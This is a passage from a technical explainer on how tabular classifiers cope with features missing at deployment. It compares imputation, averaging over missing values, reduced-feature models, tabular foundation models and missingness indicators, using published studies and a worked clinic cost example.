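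Filling all gaps the same way makes models easier to compare, but many models would handle gaps differently in practice. XGBoost, for instance, accepts missing values and sends those cases down a default branch at each split that uses the missing feature. TabFSBench therefore measures XGBoost's losses when gaps are filled with average values, and a team that relies on the default branches would need to run its own test.

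### Newer models

TabFSBench included the 2023 version of TabPFN, an early tabular foundation model. Such models are trained in advance on a huge number of tables. To classify a new case, they take it as input together with a set of labelled cases and need no further training. This should make the fourth step of a masking test quick, because the clinic can delete a feature from the labelled cases instead of retraining.

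*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) covers nine models, including four later versions of TabPFN, but it tests them on changes in class frequencies, social conditions and geography, not on missing features. According to *Learning Patient Representations from Partial Observations through Reconstruction and Latent Prediction* (2026), TabPFN accepts missing values directly, while TabICLv2 and TabFM replace them internally with column averages. Filling in column averages is therefore close to normal use for TabICLv2 and TabFM but not for TabPFN.

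Erol, Pezzoli and Kelahmet (2026), in *Data Language Models*, hid individual values at random in the test data of 15 datasets and left the training data complete. The AUC of TabPFN-2.5 fell from 0.934 to 0.920 with 10 per cent of values hidden, and to 0.754 with 70 per cent hidden. XGBoost, with gaps filled by averages, fell from 0.924 to 0.642 with 70 per cent hidden. Filling the gaps from similar cases instead raised that result to 0.689, so at least 0.047 of XGBoost's loss was failure to adapt. Schema-1, a model made by the researchers' own company, fell from 0.942 to 0.882.

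Perciballi, Fall and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts*, tested four foundation models, a random forest and XGBoost on six datasets that relate gut microbes to disease. They removed species only from the new cases and left the labelled cases complete. They kept the species they judged informative and removed others, starting with the most abundant, up to half of all species. Most losses were mild. The largest was 13 AUC points, for the foundation model TabDPT on data about inflammatory bowel disease. The researchers think many species each carry a little of the signal in that data. On one diabetes dataset, removal raised XGBoost's AUC by an average of 5.9 points. These datasets are small, and each test on the bowel-disease data had only about five cases of the rarer class.

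Adding false values did far more damage. When Perciballi and colleagues replaced zeros with amounts of the same species seen in other patients, TabDPT lost up to 32 points. They think this happened because TabDPT searches for labelled cases that resemble the new one, and the added values made the new case look unlike any of them. A zero here may mean that the species is truly absent, so the experiment doesn't directly test filling in missing values, but it shows that realistic-looking values can do harm even in features that seem unimportant.

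### What recall hides in MASH-Bench

Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *MASH-Bench*, combined four US databases covering 6,968 mass shootings. They trained models to sort the shootings into four classes by number of victims, without giving the models the victim counts. They trained on three databases at a time and tested on the fourth. The largest database, the Gun Violence Archive, lacks five features that the others record: the type of place and the attacker's age, gender, race and mental health.

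The models did badly on the Archive. To find out whether the missing features were the cause, the researchers hid the same five features in all four databases and retrained XGBoost. The table shows recall for the most severe class, the share of those incidents that the model identified.

| Database used for testing | Recall with the available features | Recall with five features hidden |
|---|---|---|
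| Kaggle | 0.544 | 0 |
| Mother Jones | 0.643 | 0 |
| Stanford | 0.795 | 0 |
| Gun Violence Archive | 0 | 0.745 |

Hiding the features sharply lowered the model's recall on three databases but raised it on the fourth, the Archive, where the model found about eight of the 11 incidents in the most severe class. It did so by flagging thousands of the Archive's 6,162 incidents. Its precision, the share of flagged incidents that really were in that class, was 0.002, hardly better than the 0.0018 expected from flagging incidents at random.

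Recall ignores false alarms, so a model can raise it by flagging more cases. A recall of zero can also mislead, because a model that never correctly chose the most severe class under its decision rule might still rank incidents usefully by score. With so few features left, both results may depend largely on which class the model predicts by default. Reporting precision and the share of cases flagged alongside recall would reveal this, and the total error cost would show whether it matters.

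Sharma and Sharma retrained the model after hiding the features, as in the fourth step of the masking test. Their results are evidence of lost information, but they cannot show how the original model would have performed with the same gaps on the three smaller databases.

They also used the method of Saerens and colleagues to correct the scores for the Archive's true class frequencies, and recall stayed at zero. They take this as evidence that the features are to blame. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the correction lowers the scores of a class that has become rarer, so it was unlikely to make a model start predicting that class.

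### Choosing a method with the wrong kind of gaps

Masking can also help a team choose between methods, provided the gaps in its tests resemble those in use. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification*, measured how a mismatch affects that choice. They used 64 datasets in which each case is a series of measurements over time. A sensor may miss scattered readings or stop recording for a while, so they removed either random points or one continuous block, then filled the gaps with straight lines between the remaining readings.

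For each dataset, the researchers trained three classifiers on complete data and picked the one that did best on validation data with missing readings. They compared the classifiers picked using the right and the wrong kind of missing readings on the same test data. Using the wrong kind lowered balanced accuracy, the average recall across classes, by 1.14 percentage points. The loss was negligible with 5 per cent of readings missing and 2.46 points with 30 per cent missing. Balanced accuracy fell on 49 datasets and rose on seven.

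Nearly all of the loss occurred when the test data had scattered gaps. MiniRocket was usually the best method there by a wide margin, but validation on blocks sometimes led to a much worse choice, and the average loss was 1.84 points. In the opposite case, validation on scattered gaps favoured MiniRocket, which also did well on blocks, and the loss of 0.44 points could have been due to chance. A mismatch between validation and test gaps therefore matters most when one method is far ahead on the type of gap that occurs in use.

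Mismatched gaps in validation changed the chosen method in 35.5 per cent of comparisons, but the new choice was better in 37.3 per cent of those cases. Even when validation used the right kind of scattered gaps, the chosen method was 2.06 points behind the best of the three, partly because the validation sets were small. With few gaps, a larger validation set may therefore help more than matching the gaps exactly. All the gaps in the study were random, and the figures could change with a broader set of methods or another way of filling the gaps.

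### Research databases and live data feeds

Hospitals usually build models from a research database, which receives records after staff have completed and corrected them. A deployed model can use only the data that has arrived by the time of the prediction, so features can be missing from the first day, even though the hospital has not withdrawn any test.

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) studied this at the University of Michigan's hospital with a model that predicts *Clostridioides difficile* infection, a bowel disease that patients can catch in hospital. Records took between a day and a week to reach the research database. The researchers built a live feed with a delay of less than eight hours and ran the model on 26,864 hospital stays without showing staff the scores.

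The AUC was 0.767, compared with 0.778 on research data from the year before, a difference well within the margin of error. The Brier score worsened much more clearly, from 0.163 to 0.189. The model ranked patients about as well as before, but its probabilities were further from the outcomes.

The live feed was not the only possible cause of the deterioration, because a year had passed between the two tests and the pandemic had changed hospital care. To separate the causes, the researchers waited until the research database held the same twelve months, then ran the model on that version too. Any gap in performance between the live and research versions of the same year had to come from the feed, while a gap between the two years of research data reflected changes in patients and care. The first gap was larger, so most of the deterioration came from the feed.

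Gaps in live data can change which model is the better choice. Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a machine learning model*, built two models to forecast how many intensive-care beds a London hospital group would need after planned operations. The simpler model used routine data such as laboratory results and details of the operation. The other also used booking forms and assessments made before surgery. These extra fields were 85 to 95 per cent complete in the historical data but 45 to 55 per cent complete in the live data. The table gives the typical error in the number of beds (the root mean square error) one day before surgery.

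| Site | Historical data, simpler model | Historical data, richer model | Live data, simpler model | Live data, richer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | 0.98 | 1.28 | 1.37 |
| B | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.46 | 1.62 |
| C | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

The richer model was as good as or better than the other model at every site on historical data, but worse at every site on live data. Both models had an AUC of 0.88 for individual patients in the live test, so AUC would not have revealed the difference. Historical data also overstated how good the hospital's existing booking records were. They beat both models at all three sites on historical data but only at site B on live data. The live test lasted three weeks and included 81 intensive-care admissions, too few to be sure which model is better in the long run, but the drop in completeness is much less likely to be due to chance.

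Other hospital teams have had the same problem. *Operationalizing a real-time scoring model to predict fall risk among older adults* describes a project that had to drop diagnosis codes from its emergency-department model because professional coders added some of them days after the visit. *DEPLOYR* reports live tests of 12 models that predict laboratory results. Their AUCs were generally several points lower than on historical data, possibly because the live system could not access some values in the research database. Matching the two sources carefully may not be enough. In *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, the features still had different distributions after the move to live data.

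If a hospital's records show when each value became available, its analysts can hide everything that would have arrived too late and repeat the masking test with those gaps. The time printed on a result may be earlier than when it became available, because staff sometimes enter measurements later and backdate them. Without reliable arrival times, analysts can instead run a silent trial like the one in Michigan, in which the model runs on live data but nobody acts on its scores. The DEPLOYR team recommends basing the final decision to use a model on the results of such a trial.

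## Predicting when a feature is missing

A patient has a result for test A but not for test B, and the clinic's classifier needs both. Half of the patients with a positive A are sick, as are 6 per cent of those with a negative A. If B is missing for reasons unrelated to the patient's health, the best scores the clinic can give are 0.50 for a positive A and 0.06 for a negative A. It may sometimes be worth obtaining B, but suppose the clinic has to decide now. It can fill in a value for B, average the classifier's output over B's possible results, or switch to a model that doesn't use B.

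### Filling in a single value

The simplest remedy is to fill in the same value for every patient. If that value is "negative", the most common result of B, the clinic treats nobody at a threshold of 0.2, which costs 800, as in the masking test. If it is "positive", all scores are 0.36 or higher, so the clinic treats everyone, and the 800 false alarms also cost 800.

For numerical features the usual constant is the mean. If 1 stands for a positive result and 0 for a negative one, B has a mean of 0.26. A logistic regression accepts such an in-between value, and because the two tests are independent given disease, this one reproduces all four of the clinic's risks:

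log-odds of disease = −4.97 + 2.77 × A + 4.39 × B.

For a patient with a positive A, setting B to 0.26 gives a score of about 0.26 (the match is a coincidence). At a threshold of 0.2, the clinic correctly treats these patients, and the total cost is 320. But if a miss costs only 1.5 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.4. The clinic then leaves these patients untreated, although half of them are sick, and the total cost is 300 instead of 220.

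A more careful clinic would predict B from the features it has. After a negative A, only 100 of 680 patients are positive on B, so the prediction is "negative". After a positive A, 160 patients are positive on B and 160 are negative, so either prediction is equally likely to be right. These patients will score 0.90 or 0.10, depending on the prediction, although their risk is 0.50. The scores are this extreme because the classifier treats a predicted B the same as a laboratory result.

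The clinic could also fill in the expected value of B given A, which is 0.5 when A is positive and 0.15 when A is negative. The logistic model then gives patients with a positive A a correct score of 0.50, but it gives those with a negative A a score of 0.013, less than a quarter of their true risk.

### Averaging over the possible values

Instead of choosing one value for B, the clinic can run the classifier once for each possible result and weight the scores by how likely each result is:

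risk given A = P(B positive given A) × score with B positive + P(B negative given A) × score with B negative.

After a positive A, the weighted average is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.50. After a negative A, it is 0.15 × 0.36 + 0.85 × 0.007 = 0.06. Both equal the true risks, and the cost at a threshold of 0.2 is 320, the lowest possible without B.

Catoire and colleagues call this marginalisation. It requires a good model of the outcome and a good estimate of how the missing features vary with the recorded ones. When several numerical features are missing, the clinic can draw many plausible sets of values and average the resulting scores. A naive Bayes classifier makes this easy, because it multiplies the odds by a separate factor for each feature and can leave out the factor for B.

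Mertens (2026), in *On the use of missing data indicators and pattern submodels*, tested averaging predictions over imputed values on simulated patients with three features, two of which could be missing. With 1,000 imputations, the 95 per cent intervals contained the patient's true risk about 95 per cent of the time in every scenario. When missing values were replaced with means instead, the intervals contained the true risk much less often, and the predicted risks were less accurate. The two methods had nearly the same AUC.

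The method is awkward to run on one new patient at a time. Mertens adds the patient's record to the training data, leaves the diagnosis blank and repeats the imputation. Catoire and colleagues point out that this requires access to such a dataset and enough computing power at deployment.

*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) describes a shortcut that estimates the same average by regression, without imputation. The clinic would use the full classifier to score past patients with complete records, then train a second model to predict those scores from the features still available. Among the 320 past patients with a positive A, 160 have a score of 0.90 and 160 have 0.10, so the second model predicts their average, 0.50. This model can be trained without diagnoses, which helps when outcomes take months to arrive, but it inherits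 any errors in the original scores.

#### C4.5's fractional cases

C4.5, a widely used program for growing decision trees, handles missing features with a form of averaging. When a case reaches a question about a missing feature, the program sends a fraction of the case down each branch, equal to the share of training cases that took that branch at that point. The final score is the average of the class frequencies at the leaves the case reaches, weighted by the fraction that reaches each leaf.

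The score depends on which test the tree uses first. If the clinic's tree splits on A first, the weights for B in the positive-A branch come only from patients with a positive A. The weights are one half each, and the score is 0.50. But B is the more informative test, so a tree-growing program would probably put it at the top. The weights then come from all patients and are 0.26 and 0.74, which gives a patient with a positive A a score of 0.31.

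### Leaving the feature out

A reduced-feature model avoids the gap because the clinic trains it without the missing feature. In the masking test, the model trained on A alone gives the right scores, 0.50 and 0.06, without estimating B.

The table compares the methods when B is missing for all 1,000 patients. A false alarm costs 1, and the three costs of a miss correspond to thresholds of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05.

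| Method | Score if A is positive | Score if A is negative | Total cost if a miss costs 1.5 | Total cost if a miss costs 4 | Total cost if a miss costs 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fill in "negative" | 0.10 | 0.007 | 300 | 800 | 920 |
| fill in "positive" | 0.90 | 0.36 | 220 | 800 | 800 |
| fill in the mean of B | 0.26 | 0.02 | 300 | 320 | 920 |
| fill in the expected value of B given A | 0.50 | 0.013 | 220 | 320 | 920 |
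| C4.5's method, with B at the top of the tree | 0.31 | 0.10 | 300 | 320 | 800 |
| average over B given A | 0.50 | 0.06 | 220 | 320 | 800 |
| reduced-feature model | 0.50 | 0.06 | 220 | 320 | 800 |

Only averaging and the reduced-feature model have the lowest cost in all three columns. Every other method leads to the right decisions at only some error costs.

### The 2007 comparison

Averaging and reduced-feature models give identical scores when the models are ideal, but with real data each has its own estimation errors, so the choice between them has to be made empirically. *Handling Missing Values when Applying Classification Models* (Saar-Tsechansky and Provost, 2007) is still one of the most direct comparisons, because it trained its main models on complete data and removed features only at prediction time.

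They used 15 datasets, some from a public repository and some about web use, and grew decision trees with a version of C4.5. To make sure the missing features mattered, they hid those in the top two levels of each tree. They compared three remedies: predicting the missing value from the other features, using C4.5's own method for handling missing values, and training a new tree without the hidden features. They repeated each experiment ten times with different splits of the data.

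Reduced-feature models lost the least accuracy. Compared with having all features known, accuracy dropped by an average of 3.76 per cent for reduced-feature models, 8.73 per cent for predicted values and 12.98 per cent for C4.5's method. Reduced-feature models beat predicted values on 14 datasets and C4.5's method on 13. On the Downsize dataset, they lost less than 1 per cent, compared with 10.97 per cent for predicted values and 8.32 per cent for C4.5's method.

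Reduced-feature models also did better than the alternatives with other kinds of classifier. With bagging, which averages trees grown on random resamples of the data (30 trees here), they beat predicted values on 12 of the 15 datasets and C4.5's method on 14. With logistic regression, where C4.5's method doesn't apply, they beat predicted values on all 15, though by a smaller average margin of 2.59 percentage points. They also came first on four business datasets with naturally occurring missing values, by 0.5 to 3.4 points.

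The size of the losses depends on the study's design. Hiding the most important features makes every remedy look worse than hiding random ones would. The main experiments cover only values missing completely at random, and the study measured only accuracy, not the cost of errors.

The study also did not test the best form of averaging. C4.5's weights are a crude estimate of how a missing feature depends on the others, and Saar-Tsechansky and Provost themselves suggest trying a model of all the features together. *A Personalized Computational Framework for Assessing the Sufficiency of Partially Observed Data* (2026) later used hospital data to compare averaging a single full model's risk scores with training a separate model for each set of available features. Averaging better predicted both prolonged ventilation and death. So it is safer to conclude that reduced-feature models beat the common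 shortcuts than that they beat averaging in general.

### When a feature is easy to guess

Predicted values and C4.5's method each did very badly on some datasets and well on others. On the Credit dataset, predicted values were 23 points behind the reduced-feature model, and on Priceline, C4.5's method was 35 points behind. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost attribute the pattern to feature imputability, which is how well the other features predict the missing one.

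Predicted values work well when imputability is high, since the guess is usually right. C4.5's method can fail badly in the same situation. Suppose two tests always agree with each other and with the diagnosis. A tree needs only one of them, so C4.5 leaves the other out. If the result of the chosen test is later missing, the tree predicts the most common class, even though the second result is in the patient's file. Imputation would recover the missing result from the second test, and a reduced-feature model would use the second test directly. Any training method that discards redundant features can cause this problem.

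When imputability is low, the advantage reverses, and C4.5's weighted average does better than imputation. In an example from the 2007 paper, the missing feature takes its most common value in 40 per cent of cases, and 80 per cent of those cases are positive, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. The other features don't help to predict the missing one, so imputation fills in the most common value and the classifier always predicts "positive", which is right 38 per cent of the time. C4.5's weighted average predicts "negative" and is right 62 per cent of the time.

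Across datasets ordered by a rough measure of imputability, the results largely followed this account. Using predicted values performed as well as reduced-feature models only where imputability was highest, while reduced-feature models performed well until it was very low. One reason is that fitting a reduced-feature model is a simpler task. Imputation requires an accurate classifier and an accurate model of every feature that might be missing, and their errors compound. If two features are missing, the model that predicts one may need the other.

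Imputability doesn't measure how much harm a wrong guess will do. Test B is moderately hard to guess from A, and a wrong guess changes the treatment at a threshold of 0.2. Test A is no easier to guess from B, but the masking test showed that a wrong guess about A makes no difference at that threshold.

### Keeping the number of models down

The drawback of reduced-feature models is that each combination of missing features needs its own model. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost consider a full set impractical to store once about a dozen features can be missing at the same time. A clinic that has kept its training data can instead train each model when a patient with that combination arrives, but this delays the prediction.

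A lack of data, as well as storage, can make it hard to keep a separate model for each pattern of missing features. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) describes pattern sub-models, a variant in which each model learns only from past patients with the same features missing, and warns that some patterns may have too few patients. In Mertens's simulations with 1,000 patients and 10 per cent of values missing, the full set of logistic sub-models failed to fit in more than 900 of 1,000 runs, because some patterns had too few patients or too few with the outcome. A clinic with complete training records avoids this shortage because it can use every record to train every reduced-feature model.

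The 2007 paper tests ways to get much of the benefit from fewer models. One is to store models for the most common patterns of gaps and use imputation for the rest. On a dataset of California house prices with eight features, and so 256 patterns, even a few stored models improved accuracy noticeably. Choosing patterns by their expected benefit worked better still:

benefit of storing a model = frequency of the pattern × (accuracy of the reduced-feature model − accuracy with imputation).

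A clinic with unequal error costs should use the difference in cost instead of the difference in accuracy. Suppose 10 per cent of patients lack only A, 2 per cent lack only B, and the software fills in either missing value as "negative". At a threshold of 0.2, a model for patients who lack only A would save nothing. A model for patients who lack only B would save 480 per 1,000 such patients, or 9.6 per 1,000 patients overall.

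Another option is a reduced-feature ensemble, which has one model for each feature, trained without it. If a patient lacks three features, the three corresponding models each make a prediction, using C4.5's method to handle the other two missing features, and the ensemble averages the results. With three features missing, these ensembles were on average 3.27 per cent more accurate than a single tree with imputation. Bagging with the same number of trees gained 1.98 per cent, so averaging several trees explains only part of the improvement. The full set of reduced-feature models gained 5.27 per cent, but for the house-price data it took more than half an hour to train, compared with about a minute for the ensemble. The ensemble's advantage over bagging shrinks as more features go missing, because each model has to handle more missing features.

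### How much better imputation helps

Imputation may not need to be accurate if the classifier is trained on imputed data, although much research on missing data aims to make it more accurate. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021) proved in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible learning algorithm, almost any way of filling in missing values leads to the best possible predictions, whatever the reason the values are missing.

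The proof relies on imputed values being recognizable. If software always fills in a missing blood pressure as 131.72, hardly any real measurement will have exactly that value. A flexible model can learn that 131.72 means "not measured" and rely on the other features instead.

The theorem assumes continuous features, and an example with a yes-or-no test shows why. Suppose half the clinic's training records lack B at random and the software fills in "negative". Patients with a positive A and a real negative B then have the same recorded values as those with a positive A and no B. Their risks are 0.10 and 0.50 respectively, but a model trained on these records has to give both groups the same score, about 0.37. A separate code for "not done" would let the model distinguish them.

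A classifier trained on complete data has never seen the traces of imputation, so the theorem offers it no protection. For this case Le Morvan and colleagues studied what happens when a perfect model of the complete data receives the exact expected value of each missing feature. The result is generally not the best prediction. With one feature missing, the error (best prediction minus actual prediction) lies between

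½ × smallest curvature × variance and ½ × largest curvature × variance,

where the variance is that of the missing feature given the recorded ones, and curvature measures how sharply the model's output bends as the feature changes. A linear model has no curvature and therefore no error. A logistic model bends upwards at low risks, so its score at the expected value of B is lower than the average of its scores. This is why patients with a negative A got 0.013 instead of 0.059. After a positive A, the two possible scores are equally far from 0.5, and the upward and downward bends cancel out.

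Results from simulations with 50 features, half of whose values were missing, matched this analysis. The perfect model, with expected values filled in for missing ones, came close to the best possible predictions except when the features were weakly correlated and the outcome changed sharply with them. There, training a neural network on the same imputed data removed most of the loss. The imputation was as accurate as it could be, so the improvement came entirely from adapting the model to it.

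*Imputation for prediction* (Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2024) measured how much accurate imputation improves prediction. The study removed 20 or 50 per cent of the values at random from 19 datasets and tried four imputation methods with three kinds of model. It scored both imputation and prediction by R², the share of variation that the estimates explain. A gain in imputation R² typically raised prediction R² by a tenth as much or less. For XGBoost, the strongest model in the study, the ratio was about 0.025 or lower. With half the values missing, replacing the worst imputation method with the best raised imputation R² by about 0.3, which would raise XGBoost's prediction R² by at most about 0.0075. Adding missingness indicators further reduced the benefit of better imputation.

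The treatment of gaps made a large difference in the 2007 study, but the two studies trained their models differently. Le Morvan and Varoquaux trained and tested on data with the same rate of missing values and the same imputation, so their models could learn to compensate for poor guesses. The models in the main 2007 experiments could not, because they were trained on complete data. A team that can retrain on imputed data should therefore spend little effort refining the imputation, whereas a team with a fixed classifier may gain a lot by replacing a constant with averaging. The 2024 study also predicted numerical outcomes from numerical features, so its exact ratios may not apply to the clinic.

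### Tabular models that refit in one pass

Reduced-feature models took a lot of computation in 2007 because each had to be trained separately. With a tabular foundation model such as TabPFN, a clinic only has to delete B from the labelled cases and run the model again. *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues, 2024) uses this to measure each feature's importance by leaving features out one at a time.

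Olsen and Christensen did the same for every possible subset of features to calculate Shapley values. These values divide a prediction among the features that contributed to it, and calculating them requires an average prediction for each subset. On an abalone dataset with eight features and 3,133 labelled cases, a version of TabPFN-2.5 covered all 256 subsets for 1,044 new cases in just over a minute on one graphics card.

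They also tried keeping the labelled cases complete and leaving the missing features blank in the new ones, so TabPFN had to handle the gaps itself. The mean squared error rose from 1.14 to 6.10. The researchers suspect that TabPFN's synthetic training data contained few entirely blank columns. Also blanking features in some of the labelled cases reduced the error to 1.25, but the run took 24 minutes.

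These errors measure how well TabPFN reproduced another model's scores, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about predicting real outcomes. It suggests that some of TabPFN's reported losses are avoidable. Erol and colleagues, for example, hid values only in the new cases. Also deleting the missing features from the labelled cases might have helped, but because the values were hidden at random, almost every new case would have needed its own run.

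Repeated runs take little computation with a few thousand labelled cases, but much more with a million. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) says that the model in effect retrains at every request for predictions unless users turn on a cache, which stores the results of processing the labelled cases. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, says that working without a cache can be too slow for production use. The company's next report, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), gives prediction times of well under a second once the cache exists. Without one, running time for tables of more than 128,000 rows grows with the square of the number of labelled cases.

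A cache built from both tests cannot be used for a patient who has only test A, because the stored results depend on every feature in the table. A team with a large table therefore has to build a separate cache for each pattern of missing features or wait for a fresh run. The 2007 formula for choosing which models to store applies equally well to caches. A clinic that uses another type of classifier would also have to validate TabPFN as a new model, whereas averaging lets it keep its current classifier.

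## When values go missing for different reasons than before

Doctors order tests for a reason, so a missing result can be evidence about the patient. A classifier that uses this evidence may predict better than one that ignores it, but only while doctors keep ordering tests in the same way.

Suppose the clinic gets its classifier from a hospital with the same mix of patients. Doctors there decide whether to order test B by how ill a patient looks, which nobody records. They order it for 90 per cent of sick patients and 30 per cent of healthy ones. Of the 320 patients with a positive A, 16 sick ones and 112 healthy ones go without B, so a patient with a positive A and no B has a risk of 16/128, or 12.5 per cent. If B were missing for reasons unrelated to whether the patient is sick, the risk would be 50 per cent.

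| Test A | Test B | Risk at the hospital | Risk ignoring who gets B |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| positive | negative | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| positive | missing | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| negative | positive | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| negative | negative | 0.02 | 0.007 |
| negative | missing | 0.009 | 0.06 |

Sick patients are three times as likely as healthy ones to get test B, so having a result triples a patient's odds of disease, whatever the result is. Not having one divides the odds by seven.

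A missingness indicator lets a model learn these two factors. *Reliable and fair machine learning for risk assessment* (Pereira Barata, 2023) replaces every missing value with 0 and adds a column that contains 1 where the value was missing and 0 elsewhere. At a threshold of 0.2, where a miss costs 4 and a false alarm costs 1, a model with this indicator costs the hospital 162 per 1,000 patients. A model that ignores who gets B costs 224, mainly because it treats the 112 healthy patients who have a positive A and no B.

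Then the clinic's machine for test B breaks, and B is missing for everyone. Half the patients with a positive A are sick, but the model with the indicator still gives them a score of 0.125. It flags nobody, so it misses all 200 sick patients, for an error cost of 800. The model that ignores who gets B gives the same patients a score of 0.50 and has an error cost of 320.

Validation at the hospital would have favoured the model that fails. Rockenschaub, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Robust prediction under missingness shifts*, note that teams usually choose a method by how well it performs on held-out data, which tends to favour models that rely on which values are missing. In this example, the indicator saves 62 per 1,000 patients under the hospital's habits and loses 480 per 1,000 during a breakdown. If the clinic otherwise ordered B as the hospital does, the indicator would lose more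 than it saved once breakdowns affected more than about 11.5 per cent of patients.

Better record-keeping can also do harm. If the clinic starts giving test B to everyone, patients with a positive A and a negative B have a risk of 0.10. The model still triples their odds because they had the test, which raises their score to 0.25, so the clinic treats them. The total cost is 240 instead of 160, even though no values are missing.

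Removing the indicator column doesn't guarantee that a model ignores which values are missing. A flexible model can learn to recognize a constant filled in for missing values, as Le Morvan and colleagues showed. XGBoost learns from the training data which branch to use when a value is missing.

If the gaps carry no information, adding a missing-value indicator does little harm with a suitable model. Pereira Barata removed 10 to 50 per cent of values at random from 22 datasets and found that, with gradient boosting, indicators did as well as imputation. The gaps were equally common in training and testing, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model trained on informative gaps is applied to data with different ones.

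### Why the reasons change

The reasons values go missing can vary over time, as tests get cheaper and guidelines change, and between hospitals, which follow different protocols. Rockenschaub and colleagues give the example of MRI scans, which doctors now order more often than they used to. According to the review *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, models with missing-value indicators may not transfer to places with other measurement protocols, but this is not a problem for a model that stays in the setting where it was developed.

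A model can change which tests doctors order. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* contrasts two ways of introducing a model. If software reads the records and flags high-risk patients, doctors may not know which features it uses, and their ordering habits may stay the same. A printed score chart lists the features, so doctors are likely to start measuring them. A missing cholesterol result then no longer means that the doctor saw no need for the test.

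A related worry is that the model's score only reflects what doctors already suspect. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* gives the example of specialized laboratory tests in a model for the early detection of sepsis. If the decision to order a test strongly affects the score, a high score may add little to the suspicion that prompted the order. The paper also reports that missing indicators for laboratory tests have improved AUC in earlier work, and says that models using them need constant monitoring and revision.

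Development teams can cause a shift themselves. Catoire and colleagues point out that a team may collect extra measurements to keep its training data complete, even though staff won't have those measurements when they use the model.

It can be hard to guess whether a missing value indicates higher or lower risk. In Catoire and colleagues' data from a trauma centre in Bordeaux, the oxygen feature was missing for 33 per cent of patients with severe injuries and only 14 per cent of the others. Yet they suggest that staff may skip pulse oximetry for accident victims who look stable, which would make a missing result reassuring.

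### When the old scores stay right

Zhou and colleagues define missingness shift as a change in the process that removes values while the patient population stays the same. The joint distribution P(X, Y) of the complete features X and the outcome Y is the same in training and deployment. A list of ones and zeros, ξ, marks which features are observed, and its probability given the other variables differs between the two.

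The old predictions can provably remain correct under two conditions. The model's input must show which values are missing, and the chance of a gap must depend only on features that are never missing, or on no features at all. Missingness shift is then a case of covariate shift, meaning that the mix of patients changes but the risk for any given combination of values and gaps stays the same.

The proof works by cancellation. Suppose nurses order B for 90 per cent of patients with a positive A and 30 per cent of those with a negative A, regardless of anything else. Among patients with a positive A and no B, the risk is

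(160 × 0.1) / (320 × 0.1) = 0.50.

The factor of 0.1 appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. When the machine breaks, the factor becomes 1 and the risk is still 0.50. At the hospital in the earlier example, the factor was 0.1 for sick patients and 0.7 for healthy ones, so it did not cancel.

Rockenschaub and colleagues extend the result to any gaps that depend only on the values still observed. They call a shift ignorable if this condition holds both in training and at deployment. The best possible prediction for each pattern of gaps is then the same in both settings. If the condition fails in either, the best predictions may differ.

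This result weakens a common argument for multiple imputation, that robust predictions require an unbiased model of the complete data. Under an ignorable shift, any method that learns the best prediction for each pattern of missing values is sufficient, including one that uses the pattern as a feature.

Those predictions can be hard to learn when data are limited. If nurses skip B for 10 per cent of patients with a positive A, the hospital has only 32 patients from whom to estimate a risk that will apply to all 320 after the breakdown. If nurses always order B after a positive A, the hospital has no such patients. Rockenschaub and colleagues found in experiments that different methods were robust to different ignorable shifts, although in theory every method could have been robust to all of them.

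### When a gap looks like a real value

You can't add an indicator for missing values if you can't tell which values are missing. The vaccination records that prompted the work of Zhou and colleagues had this problem. A regional healthcare provider had tested 121,329 adults for Covid-19, and its records showed 40.5 per cent of them as vaccinated. According to national data, the true figure for adults in the region was between 75.7 and 90.3 per cent. Many people had probably been vaccinated at a pharmacy or a sports stadium without the provider being told, and its records did not distinguish them from people who were unvaccinated.

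When missing values look like zeros, the old predictions generally stop being the best ones, even if the gaps are completely random. Zhou and colleagues show how bad they can get with an example that has two features:

X₂ = a × X₁ + noise

Y = b × X₁ + c × X₂ + noise.

X₁ and both noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. In training, both features are observed, and the best linear prediction is b × X₁ + c × X₂. At deployment, X₁ is always recorded as zero, so the same model predicts c × X₂.

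When b = 3, c = 1 and a = −3, the direct effect of X₁ on the outcome cancels its effect through X₂. Y then has a variance of only 2, which is also the average squared error of always guessing the mean. The old model's error is b² + 1 = 10, because it relied on X₁ to remove the large variation that X₁ causes in X₂, and without X₁ that variation stays in the prediction. The best linear model for the new data gives X₂ a weight of 0.1 instead of 1, and its error is 1.9. With c = 1 and a = −b, a large enough b makes the old model worse than guessing the mean by any factor.

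#### Correcting for unrecorded values

The obvious remedy, estimating how many values are missing in each dataset, is generally impossible. For example, if 25 per cent of patients have a recorded vaccination, it may be that half are vaccinated and staff record half of those, or that a quarter are vaccinated and staff record them all.

The change in recording is easier to measure. A recorded vaccination is always real, so if the true vaccination rate is the same in both datasets, any difference in the recorded rates comes from record-keeping. For each feature, Zhou and colleagues calculate

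q = share of non-zero values at deployment / share of non-zero values in training.

If the recorded rate falls from 80 to 40 per cent, q is 0.5. Randomly deleting half of the recorded vaccinations from the training data makes that data match the deployment data. The provider can then retrain any kind of model on the modified data, without outcomes from the new period.

If recording improves, q is above 1 and deletion can't help. A linear model still has an exact correction. Its weights depend on how the features vary together, which the provider can measure in the new data without outcomes, and on how each feature varies with the outcome. The provider takes the latter from the training data and multiplies it by q:

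new weights = (average of x xᵀ at deployment)⁻¹ × (q × average of x y in training),

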